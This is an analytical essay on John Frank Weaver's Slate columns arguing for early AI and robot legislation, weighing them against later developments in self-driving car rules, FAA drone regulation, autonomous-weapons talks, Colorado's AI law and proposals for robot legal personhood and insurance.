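# John Frank Weaver's Slate columns on regulating AI and robots

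## The columns and the case for legislating early

John Frank Weaver is an American lawyer who writes about how the law should treat machines that make decisions. His columns on the subject appeared in Future Tense, a series on technology and society that the online magazine Slate ran with Arizona State University and the think tank New America. Weaver calls a device or program autonomous if it makes decisions without direct human input or supervision. His definition covers self-driving cars, drones and even a simple Twitter bot. His central claim was that legislators should pass laws on such machines often and early, before companies sell them widely and before anyone knows their effects well.

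Weaver came to AI law from commercial real estate. According to Ogilvie's *Ushering AI Into the Legal Field* (2024), a little over a decade earlier he read a New York Times article suggesting that self-driving cars would be widely available by 2020, and he saw in it an "undiscovered country of legal work". His firm, McLane Middleton, near Boston, let him explore it. By 2024 he chaired the firm's AI practice and still practiced real estate law.

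Weaver published *Robots Are People Too* (2013) before most of the columns. The book has chapters on suing a robot, a "Uniform Artificial Intelligence Act", zoning, police searches and future United Nations conventions. Its argument starts from a distinction between strong and weak AI, which getAbstract's summary of the book sets out. Strong AI would think as well as a person or better, and in 2013 it existed only in fiction. Weak AI matches or beats human intelligence at particular things in limited situations, as a search engine or satellite navigation does. Weaver argued that weak AI alone would force changes in American law as it appeared in more products.

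In April 2024, Slate's author page for Weaver gave a count of 23 pieces but listed 20, under the heading *Recently by John Frank Weaver*. Fifteen of those listed date from 2014 to 2016, including nine from 2014. Several concern drones and who may regulate them. Three from 2015 and 2016 concern police work, such as whether officers need a warrant for the data in a self-driving car. Others discuss who is responsible for what a machine does, whether courts should treat robots as persons, whether the First Amendment covers what robots say, and which treaties should govern "killer robots". The five later pieces, from 2017 to 2022, return mostly to the status of robots and to what AI companies owe the people who use their products.

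### Legal persons, states and the federal government

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, including human beings and corporations. Public.Law's *person* notes that the word, when Congress uses it in a statute, normally includes companies, associations, firms and partnerships. A corporation can own a warehouse, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit without anyone believing that it has feelings. COHUBICOL's *Legal subject* compares this status to an avatar that lets its holder play certain roles in law, and distinguishes it from moral personhood. When Weaver proposed personhood for robots in July 2014, he meant it in this limited legal sense. A Quartz article at the time explained the idea as a matter of who or what can be taken to court.

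The federal government and the states divide power over cars differently than they do over drones. *AV Policy Section II*, a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, assigns safety standards for new vehicles and the management of recalls to the federal government. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. They also decide who may test automated vehicles on their roads. California used its conditions for testing to regulate the steering wheel, even though it is part of vehicle design.

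States have less room to regulate airspace. In its *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) claims exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at any altitude. States may still legislate on privacy, trespass, police warrants and land use, including where drones take off and land. But if a city banned drones from all of its airspace to protect privacy, federal law would very likely pre-empt, or override, the ban. The fact sheet is the agency's account of its own powers, and the title of Weaver's column of 5 March 2014 suggests that the FAA might be wrong about its authority over drones.

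### What the machines could do in 2014

The best-known self-driving cars were Google's. The company had started with Toyota Priuses and trained operators, and by eWeek's account its cars had covered more than 700,000 miles. The cars were less capable than that mileage suggested. MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014) explained that a car could drive itself only where Google had mapped the exact route, including driveways, and that such maps covered only a few thousand of the millions of miles of road. Google had not yet driven the cars in snow and did not test them in heavy rain. The sensors could not tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, and the car would not have detected a police officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, volunteered these limits but still hoped to have the cars ready by the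 time his 11-year-old son was old enough to drive, at 16.

Drones were technically more advanced, but few could be used commercially. Hobbyists could fly them without federal approval if they followed FAA guidelines. For commercial work, the FAA had certified two models, and both could fly only in the Arctic (FAA 2014). The agency expected as many as 7,500 small commercial drones by 2018 if the necessary rules were in place. Police forces, fire services and public universities flew drones under individual authorisations, and FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2015) counts 609 of these for 2014. Weaver was therefore asking for laws on machines that almost nobody could yet buy or lawfully use for profit.

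### A car without a steering wheel

Weaver makes his full argument for early legislation in *We Need to Pass Legislation on Artificial Intelligence Early and Often*, published in Slate on 12 September 2014. He begins with the car that Google had announced that May. Google's *Just press go* describes a two-seater with a top speed of 25 miles an hour, a button to start, a button to stop, and no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. According to Weaver, some observers thought the design broke California's statute on autonomous vehicles, which required that a driver be able to take over if the system failed, and Google replied that an on/off button was enough. He writes that California then released regulations that proved Google wrong, because they required a test driver to be able to take "active physical control", "meaning with a steering wheel and brakes". Weaver approves of this requirement,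 writing "good for you, California."

According to the IT Law Wiki, California actually proposed the regulations in November 2013 and adopted them on 19 May 2014, eight days before Google announced the car. The text reprinted in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who can take over active physical control at any time, but the rules do not mention a steering wheel. Bernard Soriano, the state official in charge of the rules, told the Wall Street Journal that such wording made a wheel and pedals mandatory, according to Electronic Design's *California wants autonomous cars to have steering wheels*. Google offered little resistance. The Next Web's *Google's self-driving cars will get a steering wheel and pedals for testing* (2014) reported that the company would fit temporary controls, and Google had said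 from the start that its safety drivers would begin with versions that had manual controls.

The true sequence suits Weaver's thesis better than his own version does. California wrote a general rule for converted Priuses before Google revealed its new car, and the rule already covered the new design, which is what early legislation is meant to do. But legislating before a technology arrives requires assumptions about what it will look like. The drafters assumed an ordinary car with a driver in the driver's seat, and Google's new car was an attempt to do without one. The statute behind the rules makes a similar assumption. Section 38750 of the vehicle code, as ETO AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* reproduces it from a later bill, lists the brake, the accelerator pedal and the steering wheel among the ways for an operator to take control.

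### The other early rules

After discussing California, Weaver lists responses he calls "wonderfully swift." Four states had passed laws on autonomous cars before anyone could buy one. The FAA was drafting drone regulations, and courts had begun to decide drone cases. Some states and towns wanted police to get a warrant before using a drone, and Indiana and Oregon had, by Weaver's account, tried to ban drones altogether. At least one urban planner was working on zoning provisions with fly and no-fly zones for cities. The United Nations had begun to consider how military drones fit into international law.

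Weaver writes that this activity was "not targeted so much at pure government regulation like registration, permitting, etc." He sees legislators protecting people's safety in the case of cars and the FAA's drone rules, their privacy in the case of the states, and their lives in the case of military drones. This is a fair account of the purpose, but it misdescribes the content of at least California's regulations. Those regulations, as reprinted by Autoblog, protect people mostly through ordinary licensing, with rules on permits, registration and insurance. A manufacturer had to show that it could pay five million dollars in damages, identify each vehicle by its number and plate, test under controlled conditions first, and run a training programme for its drivers. A test driver needed three years with a licence and ten years without a conviction for drunk driving. The fee was $150 for up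 to ten cars and twenty drivers.

Some items on the list also had a weaker legal basis than others. A warrant requirement for police drones is within what FAA lawyers now say states may do, but a no-fly zone over a whole city very likely is not. Weaver presents both as good examples without asking which government had the power to act. That matters for a thesis about speed, because a city can pass an ordinance quickly and then find that it had no authority to do so.

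### The Industrial Revolution

Weaver's argument rests mainly on a historical claim. He writes that economists and historians usually credit the technology of the Industrial Revolution with creating a large American middle class, but that this is "only partly true." In his account, the machines made that middle class possible, but the prosperity spread because of laws that set minimum wages, limited child labour, protected unions, and regulated workplace safety and the environment.

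Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two of the three winners of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, provide good evidence for this from the British cotton trade. According to MIT Stone Center (2026), spinning machines made thread cheap and weavers gained, but the power loom then mechanised weaving itself, and handloom weavers' wages and working conditions deteriorated. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery would necessarily benefit workers, but he changed his mind when he saw this collapse. Cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain, yet Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that real wages for cotton weavers did not rise for decades. Weaver is right that productivity alone does not ensure that workers benefit.

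Acemoglu and Johnson also qualify Weaver's argument. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough hiring in neighbouring parts of the economy. They add that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share. Weaver's list covers workers' bargaining power, mainly through union law and the minimum wage, but includes nothing to promote new tasks or hiring. A country could pass every statute he names and still see wages stagnate if its firms used machines only to replace people. According to the summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, workers will need bargaining power even if AI does create new tasks for them. The evidence comes from early industrial Britain, while Weaver is writing about the United States in the mid-20th century, so it supports his mechanism more than his account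 of that period.

The analogy also has a problem with timing, which is the point of the column. Legislators wrote the labour laws that Weaver admires after decades of factory work, when the injuries and child labour were plain to see. The history is therefore a good argument for legislating without waiting a century, but a much weaker one for legislating before the effects are known. Weaver could reply that several generations of workers suffered because of the delay. That is a serious reply, but it does not show that a legislature in 1800 would have known what to enact.

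### A hundred years, thirty years, twenty years

"But those laws took 100 years," Weaver continues. "We don't get that much time anymore." He counts about 30 years between factory robots, which hurt blue-collar workers from the 1960s, and Amazon, which hurt small businesses from the 1990s. He counts about 20 more between the arrival of the internet and that of AI and autonomous devices. He argues that the first two waves were so hard on working people partly because the country never changed its laws in response, as it had for the Industrial Revolution.

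The three numbers measure two different things, so they don't form a single shrinking series. The hundred years is how long the law took to catch up with a technology, while the thirty and the twenty are gaps between one technology and the next. A legislature can keep working on factory robots after the internet arrives, and the United States could have passed a law on automation in 1995 or 2005. The most charitable reading is that each new technology harms workers whom the last one already weakened, so the harm from delay builds up. That is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the three numbers.

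The last interval also depends on counting autonomous devices as having already arrived, when Google's car could not yet drive in the snow. Driverless cars arrived more slowly than the article that first caught Weaver's attention had suggested. In July 2026, vehicles that need no human driver were still largely confined to taxi and ride-hailing services in certain cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

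### From safety rules to wages

Weaver concludes that the technology will develop "almost certainly faster than we can legislate it", and that legislators must therefore get ahead of it now. He warns that if they do not, the problems that working Americans and the middle class have had over several decades "will only get worse."

This conclusion is about wages and jobs, but the rules he has praised are about crashes, privacy and killing. He connects the two through the idea of welfare, arguing that the new rules target people "in much the same way" that the old ones targeted people and labour. But a rule that puts a trained driver in a test car protects the pedestrian in front of it without helping the taxi driver whose job the finished car will take. The column proposes no labour law, tax or retraining scheme, so every state could follow its examples and leave the distribution of income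 unchanged. The book does not seem to have started from workers either, since the publisher's description of Weaver (2013) speaks of protecting the companies that make robots and the people who buy and use them.

Drafters can write a rule for cars to address jobs. A California bill from the 2023–2024 session lists "job security" alongside public safety among its aims, in the text on LegiPlex. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it on 22 September 2023, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. It came nine years after Weaver's column and is closer to the column's conclusion than anything on his list.

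Weaver pays even less attention to the word "often" in the title than to wages. If the technology moves faster than legislators can, the first law will soon be out of date, so the case for early legislation depends on somebody revising it. Weaver hopes that the FAA's drafters will plan for future drones, but he suggests no review date, no expiry clause, and no event, such as a number of vehicles sold or a kind of accident, that would trigger a revision.

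Devices of this sort already existed. California's testing permits last one year, after which a manufacturer has to apply again, although this checks the company and leaves the rule unchanged. The state also handled testing and public use separately. The Associated Press's *Self-driving cars now need a permit in California* (2014) reported that the first permits, issued four days after Weaver's column, covered three companies and 29 vehicles, and that the motor vehicle department had until the end of the year to write separate rules for cars the public could use. Two years later the federal regulator, NHTSA, committed in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* to publish the next update within one year, or sooner if necessary.

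## How early rules for cars, drones and AI have fared

### Cars in Nevada and California

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in June 2011, three years before Weaver's column, and soon had to rewrite it. In *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, the law professor Ryan Calo explained that the act required the state's motor vehicle department to write regulations allowing autonomous cars on the highways, set safety and performance standards, and designate testing areas. Calo knew of no law that prohibited driverless cars, so Nevada was officially approving something that was probably already legal.

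According to Calo in The Fiscal Times (2014), Nevada acted hastily under Google's influence and wrote its first law for fully autonomous cars like Google's, while Audi and others were selling partly autonomous ones. The legislature repealed that law and replaced it with a 2013 version that excluded driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, unless they let a car drive without a human controlling or monitoring it. Nevada's legislators had based their idea of a whole technology on one company's product, which is a real danger of legislating early. But the mistake did little harm, because nobody could yet buy a fully autonomous car and the legislature corrected the law within two years.

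California's 2014 rule requiring a trained test driver in the driver's seat lasted longer. In December 2015 the state's motor vehicle department published draft rules for cars the public could use, and these still required a licensed driver and a steering wheel. Google objected. The department dropped the requirement in rules that took effect in April 2018. Companies could then test cars or sell rides in them with nobody in the driver's seat, provided that the cars had a communication link to a remote operator and the police had a plan for dealing with them. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, received the first permit for driverless testing that October.

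The permits also let the state stop a company from operating driverless cars. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Within weeks the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, without needing a new statute or a court judgment.

Traffic law took longer to adjust. The 2018 rules allowed cars with no driver inside, but police still had to address a traffic ticket to a driver. Only since July 2026 have officers been able to send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. California is still the best evidence for Weaver's "early and often" approach. The state wrote a rule before the product existed, got part of it wrong, and changed it at about the time companies were ready to use the change. It could do this because the legislature had left most of the detail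 to an agency, an approach Weaver did not recommend in his September column.

### Drones and the FAA

A company could look for a state that allowed its self-driving car, but to fly a delivery drone it needed permission from the FAA, which rarely gave it. Weaver questioned the agency's power to require that permission in a column of 5 March 2014, which appears in full on sUAS News as *Maybe the FAA doesn’t have the authority to regulate unmanned aerial vehicles* (2014). He imagined a company that delivered beer by drone and set out how he would defend it against a fine.

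Weaver began with the statute and regulations behind the FAA's authority. Neither defined unmanned aircraft, so the agency was applying rules meant for manned planes, which he compared to "using telegraph laws to regulate the Internet." He also objected that the FAA had governed drones since 1990 mostly through policy notices and guidance documents, which, unlike regulations, do not have to go through public comment. One document the agency often cited, on model aircraft, only encouraged voluntary compliance. Finally, Congress had ordered the FAA in 2012 to write drone rules, which Weaver expected around September 2015, but had not confirmed that the agency already had power over drones.

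Weaver added that a beer drone could fly low, in a class of airspace that reaches at least 700 feet in the eastern United States. According to an FAA document, air traffic control had no authority to manage traffic there. Les Dorr of the FAA replied that uncontrolled did not mean unregulated. Dorr had the stronger argument, because air traffic control is only one of the agency's services, and flight rules can still apply where controllers don't manage traffic.

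The day after the column appeared, a judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA fines, ruled against the FAA's attempt to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for careless or reckless flying. The FAA alleged that a communications company had paid Pirker to photograph the University of Virginia from a drone, according to *Ruling on Drone Regulation is Only Minor Setback for FAA* (2014), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. Fortune's *Judge* (2014) reported that the decision immediately opened American skies to at least some commercial drones, but Calo, in *Drones*, warned that it did not necessarily mean beer deliveries could resume. Weaver's column on the ruling, published on 7 March, was titled *Judge Clears Path for Beer-Delivery Drones—Almost*.

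The FAA appealed at once, and in November 2014 the full board reversed the judge. It held that an "aircraft" is any device used for flight, with or without a pilot on board, so the rule against reckless flying applied to Pirker's styrofoam plane. Pirker settled for $1,100 in January 2015, the same month Weaver published *America's 14th-Century Drone Policies*. The board's ruling went against Weaver's argument that the law did not cover drones. His complaint about procedure remained open, because the board did not decide whether the FAA could ban commercial flights through policy notices.

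The FAA had not issued a final rule for small drones by the end of September 2015. The rule it issued in June 2016 let a certified operator fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for profit, in daylight, within the operator's sight and generally no higher than 400 feet. In *Flying Under the Radar*, Maher (2017) argues that the delays and the moratorium on commercial use had hampered the industry and withheld benefits from the public. Maher also thinks the final rules revived an old uncertainty about how close to the ground federal authority extends. Widener (2016) writes that, in practice, a landowner's right to control the air just above a garden may conflict with a registered drone owner's right to fly there.

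The FAA has since loosened the rule. According to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot, it proposed in 2019 to let operators fly at night without a special waiver and to allow flights over populated areas. A final version took effect in 2021. Flights beyond the operator's sight, which most deliveries require, still needed case-by-case permission. The FAA did not propose a general rule for them until August 2025, more than eleven years after Weaver's column.

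The FAA's broad claims of authority also discouraged the local laws that Weaver wanted. The 2014 Los Angeles Times opinion piece *FAA should curb its regulatory authority over commercial drone use* proposed zoning rules that would allow wide drone use in commercial and farming areas and set tighter limits over homes, with temporary permits for wedding photographers and estate agents. It predicted that few local officials would try such measures until the FAA signalled that it would allow them.

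The history of drones supports Weaver more than the history of cars does. Early car legislation mostly added conditions to something already legal, but the FAA treated commercial drone flight as forbidden until it had written a rule, so every year without one extended the ban. An industry in that position benefits more from early rules and is harmed more by an agency's delay.

### Autonomous weapons

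International law has moved even more slowly. Weaver published *We Need These Three International Treaties to Govern “Killer Robots”* on 1 December 2014. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines these weapons as ones that, once activated, can attack people and objects without further human intervention. According to Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), the subject had been rising on the United Nations' agenda since 2013. The main forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, whose members had held only three informal expert meetings on it by October 2016. By 2022, Russell writes, 30 countries supported a treaty to ban the weapons, but the United States and Russia resisted binding rules. More than a dozen countries were working on advanced versions, and armed forces were already using some in conflicts.

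Weaver was right that time was short, since a treaty agreed in 2014 would have had fewer weapons to deal with. Diplomats did begin early, but their talks have moved slowly because powerful states disagree about whether to accept limits at all, and an earlier start does little to resolve that. His advice to start early works much better for a legislature that can act by majority vote than for negotiations where every important party can refuse.

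### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in May 2024, went beyond one kind of machine. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful worse treatment because of traits such as race or sex. Companies using them generally also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the systems' likely effects. Businesses criticised these duties as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

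No company ever had to comply with them. The legislature originally set a start date of 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 it postponed the date to 30 June 2026. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

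The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, mostly requires companies to disclose information to people. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output such as a prediction, score or ranking. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, says the law applies when the output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. It covers decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. A company must give notice that it uses the technology. If it turns someone down or offers worse terms, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language. The person can ask how to correct wrong personal data, but cannot have a score or prediction corrected.

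The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state was still drafting the detailed rules in October 2026. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Jordan Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) asked that the rules not apply until at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw also complained that the state had not published an estimate of compliance costs. Three consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

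Colorado supports Weaver's argument the least of these cases. The 2024 act protected nobody, and companies spent two years preparing for duties that the legislature then removed. But the act failed because of a lawsuit and objections to its cost and scope, not because technology overtook it, and a legislature that had waited until 2030 might have met the same opposition. No company ever had to perform the original duties, so nobody can say whether they would have reduced discrimination.

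### The case for holding back

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should rarely write laws for particular technologies. By Dickinson's account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it. Comic books, radio and video games caused similar alarm. Dickinson prefers the general law of contract, property, crime and tort (civil claims for harm), which judges can extend case by case. Any change made for a new technology should be "rare, modest, and general."

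The argument depends on three claims. First, legislatures cannot know enough about a technology that is still changing, so they commit to rules before anyone has worked out which problems the rules should address. Second, large companies have more at stake in the details than the public does, and they shape the rules to suit themselves. Third, once agencies have rules, burdensome procedures make those rules so hard to update that officials rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement instead.

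Nevada and California support Dickinson's claim about knowledge, since legislators or officials in both states misjudged the cars that were coming. Dickinson also warns that early law can lock in early designs, but neither state's law did. California's rule delayed public-road testing of the car without a steering wheel, and the state then changed it.

The evidence that rules favour large companies is stronger, but it has little to do with timing. Dickinson's example of premature regulation is a 2024 Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it did not have the means to comply. But the law came late, when social media was about twenty years old. The ACLU (2026) argues that American drone rules increasingly reserve the technology for police,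 government and big companies, because those are the groups that lobby Congress and the FAA. Those rules also came late. A legislature that waits will still be lobbied, and the lobbyists may be richer by the time it acts.

Dickinson and Weaver both criticize regulation by guidance document, but they recommend opposite remedies. Weaver complained in 2014 that the FAA had governed drones for over twenty years without proper rulemaking, and he wanted rules written for drones. Dickinson would rather rely on old, general law. The Pirker case partly supports both. A general rule against reckless flying turned out to cover a styrofoam drone, as Dickinson would expect. But that rule was only useful for punishing bad flights, and the industry had to wait until 2016 for rules on how a careful company could get permission to fly.

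Dickinson's approach therefore suits cars better than drones. Courts can deal with harm as it arises when people may use a machine unless a law forbids it, but legislative restraint leaves a ban in place when an agency forbids use until it has issued a rule. Dickinson's examples from publishing and entertainment are also a poor guide to machines that can run people over, although tort law at least gives an injured person a claim.

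### Balanced drafting and adaptive laws

Weaver addressed the worry about innovation in a column of 8 May 2017, which his law firm, McLane Middleton, republished. The column supports a right to an explanation, which would require companies to tell people how an AI system reached a decision about them. Weaver wanted to know why his Amazon Echo, a speaker that chooses music based on a household's past requests, had played the rapper Sir Mix-a-Lot after children's songs and show tunes.

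His model was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, due to apply from May 2018. It requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Weaver took this to mean that Europeans would get an explanation every time an AI used their data to recommend something. He overstated the duty, which centres on decisions with legal or similarly serious effects and not on recommendations such as which song to play. He was more careful about what an explanation would contain. The regulation set no format, and he cited a proposal by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman that an explanation should at least show how a system's input data relate to its predictions. A rejected borrower could then learn whether belonging to a minority had made a loan less likely.

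Thomas Burri, a professor of international law, gave Weaver the case against requiring developers to explain AI decisions. If developers must think about the explanation before anything else, Burri asked, "does that stifle innovation and development?" Some decisions are hard to explain even with full access to the program, and an explanation might expose trade secrets. Weaver answered that policymakers could work with experts on "balanced regulations" that leave companies room to innovate and give consumers meaningful control. The aim is sensible, but he did not say which explanations a company could refuse to give or who would decide.

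Colorado's new law requires an explanation only after an unfavourable decision, and only in areas such as jobs and loans, so it does not cover choices such as playing a Sir Mix-a-Lot song. Weaver had thought an American legislature was unlikely to adopt a similar right "anytime soon", and the Colorado law came nine years later. It is narrower than the right he described, which would also cover everyday choices, such as a self-driving car's decision to leave the highway. But it suggests that balanced drafting is possible, at least on paper.

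Martin Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, offers a more exact reply to Dickinson's point about knowledge. He proposes that legislators pass laws now that change automatically as AI develops. A law could impose a duty once a model passes a set benchmark, or tighten restrictions as models grow more capable. It could also provide for different outcomes, with measures such as extra unemployment benefits or higher taxes on the rich if AI caused job losses, and better sick leave if employment grew. Companies would know the rules in advance, and few of the rules would apply on the first day.

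This would supply what Weaver's September column lacked, a method for the "often" and a link to wages. Legislators would still have to choose in advance what to measure. Nevada's mistake was its definition of the car, and a trigger tied to that definition would have gone off at the wrong time or not at all. Employment figures are also a poor trigger for AI policy unless someone can separate the effect of AI from that of a recession. Skladany rightly notes that legislators could always amend an adaptive law, but it would then depend on an attentive legislature, just as an ordinary law does.

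Adaptive drafting would have helped most with drones, where Congress could have written the law so that certain low-risk flights became legal if the FAA missed its deadline. It would have helped much less in Colorado, because no benchmark could have settled the disagreement between businesses and consumer groups over which duties were worth their cost.

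## Making the robot liable: insurance and limited legal personhood

An early law on autonomous machines has to settle who pays when one of them hurts somebody. Weaver's answer, in his Slate column of 27 July 2014, *Courts Increasingly Treat Corporations Like People. They Should Treat Robots Like People, Too*, was that state legislatures and Congress should give machines limited legal personhood, a short list of rights and duties chosen because they benefit human beings. His five proposals cover contracts, insurance, liability, the care of children, and allowing machines to count as authors and inventors.

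### From corporations to robots

Weaver begins with Burwell v. Hobby Lobby, which the Supreme Court had decided the month before. He writes that the court recognised a corporate right to religious freedom under the First Amendment. The court actually relied on a federal statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, and did not decide the First Amendment question. This statutory basis supports Weaver's argument. The ruling depended partly on the word "person" in an act of Congress, so it shows that a legislature can give a particular right to something that is not human.

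Weaver writes that American law first treated corporations as persons to promote banks, insurers, water companies and transport companies, which people then saw as providing essential public services. These companies needed some of the rights and duties of real people to do their work. Weaver concedes that "we've gone too far" since then, but he thinks the original reasoning is sound and applies to robots. In his view, a legislature should give a machine a right if it helps the machine to help people. Religious freedom fails that test because having a religion would not make a Google car drive better.

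The comparison with corporations works well for contracts but less well for liability. A corporation usually has its own money and directors who can lose their jobs, but a delivery drone has neither, so an injured person depends on the insurance somebody has bought for it. The Future of Life Institute (2016), an AI think tank, observed that greater autonomy and physical presence make AI systems seem more human-like than corporations. Those qualities might suggest giving AI systems more rights, but they wouldn't help an injured person collect compensation.

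### What the machine could do and owe

Weaver wants machines to be able to make contracts because much of their work will consist of small transactions. He imagines a family that expects a Curious George Blu-ray from an Amazon drone and instead gets a disturbing DVD about cosmetic testing on monkeys. When the family complains to Amazon, it must be able to rely on its contract with the drone. A shopper who lets supermarket software choose and order the groceries should likewise not be able to avoid paying by claiming that software cannot make a contract.

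American law had mostly solved this problem before he wrote. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviews the deal. The parties are the people or companies using the programs, so the shopper has to pay and the retailer has to deliver, although neither program is a legal person.

The proposals on insurance and liability are more important, and they depend on each other. Each autonomous machine would carry its own insurance. Its liability would be "self-contained", meaning that the machine and its insurance, not a blameless owner or operator, would cover harm it caused while acting autonomously.

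Suppose a drone flying itself hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to show that the drone was acting autonomously and caused the injury. If the owner had done nothing wrong, the pedestrian would sue the drone instead, and its insurer would pay any settlement or court award. Weaver thinks this protects victims because the insurance is always available and may pay faster. He also expects it to encourage sales, because buyers would not be personally liable for accidents their autonomous cars caused while driving themselves, and companies could estimate their costs in advance.

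Weaver compares the owner to a bystander who did nothing to cause an accident. But an owner buys the machine, sends it out and benefits from the trip. An employer is a closer comparison, and American law generally makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness at work even when the employers did nothing wrong.

Weaver also does not say what standard a court should use to judge the machine. If the court asked whether the drone had flown as well as a reasonable operator would have flown it, the victim would still have to prove that it had not, and the insurer could contest every claim. If the drone were liable whenever it caused harm, payment would probably be quicker, but only because nobody would have to prove fault. A legislature can remove that requirement without creating a new legal person. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving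 car pays the victim directly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The strangest of Weaver's four proposals concerns child care. He notes that custody of a child passes during the day from parents to a school, to a babysitter and back again. When a parent leaves a child with a robot nanny to run errands, Weaver wants the robot to be the child's guardian and take on the liability, because the parent is not there to watch. He assumes the robot is well designed, tested and vetted. He thinks the arrangement would encourage manufacturers to design robots for the role and parents to try them.

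A human babysitter does not become a child's legal guardian by looking after the child for an afternoon, so the robot would have a higher status than the person it replaced. Guardians also make decisions, such as whether to agree to medical treatment, and insurance does not help with those. The arrangement gives manufacturers a reason to build better nannies only if they bear some of the cost of a bad one.

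### An invented example: a $300,000 injury and a $100,000 policy

In a hypothetical case, a shop owns an autonomous delivery drone with $100,000 of liability insurance. The drone falls on a pedestrian and causes $300,000 of injury. The drone owns nothing, but the shop and the manufacturer can both pay whatever they owe.

The result depends on which version of Weaver's rule a legislature adopts. In one passage he protects an owner "who did nothing wrong". In another, about cars, he describes a law that "prevents plaintiffs from suing the owner", with no exception for careless owners. The table shows who bears the loss under ordinary law and under each version, assuming that the drone is liable whenever it causes harm and that the pedestrian can still sue the manufacturer over a defect.

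| Cause of the accident | Ordinary negligence and product liability | Law protects blameless owners | Law protects all owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop carelessly skipped a repair | Insurer $100,000; shop $200,000 | Insurer $100,000; shop $200,000 | Insurer $100,000; victim $200,000 |
| The manufacturer sold a defective drone | Manufacturer $300,000 | Insurer $100,000; manufacturer $200,000 | Insurer $100,000; manufacturer $200,000 |
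| Nobody was careless and the drone had no defect | Victim $300,000 | Insurer $100,000; victim $200,000 | Insurer $100,000; victim $200,000 |

Weaver's plan does best in the last row. Ordinary law usually compensates a victim only if someone was careless or a product was defective, so the pedestrian here would get nothing. Self-contained liability would provide $100,000. But if a law protected all owners, a victim of the shop's carelessness would lose $200,000 that ordinary law would have made the shop pay. If the law protected the manufacturer as well, the victim of a defective drone would lose the same amount.

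The wider protection also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose the repair would have cost $15,000 and cut the chance of the accident by ten percentage points. It would have prevented $30,000 of harm on average, so a shop liable for the full $300,000 would have good reason to pay for it. A shop that nobody can sue would consider only its insurance premium. Even an insurer that inspected every drone and priced the risk exactly would charge just $10,000 more for the unrepaired one, because its payout would be capped at $100,000. The shop would save $5,000 by skipping the repair.

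A higher compulsory minimum would fix most of this. California's 2014 testing rules required manufacturers to show that they could pay $5 million, and a policy of that size would cover the pedestrian in full. It would also cost more, which would discourage some of the buyers Weaver wants to attract. He doesn't say how high the minimum should be, even though how well his plan protects people depends on it, because the machine has no other money.

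### The retailer's agent

Weaver gives the delivery drone two conflicting roles. When it replaces a delivery person, he wants it to be the retailer's agent, so that the contracts it makes bind the retailer. A family that received the monkey DVD by mistake could therefore complain to Amazon. But elsewhere in the column he writes that if an autonomous drone were responsible for delivering the DVD, the family could sue the drone "rather than Amazon".

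With a human courier, the retailer would have to honour the contract and would usually also be liable for the courier's carelessness on the job. Under Weaver's proposal, the retailer would keep the benefit of having an agent but lose much of the responsibility. He defends this by citing the retailer's "relative innocence", since a store would have little direct contact with an order that software planned and a drone delivered. But the store has so little contact because it chose to sell groceries that way, which is a poor reason to send a dissatisfied customer to an insurer.

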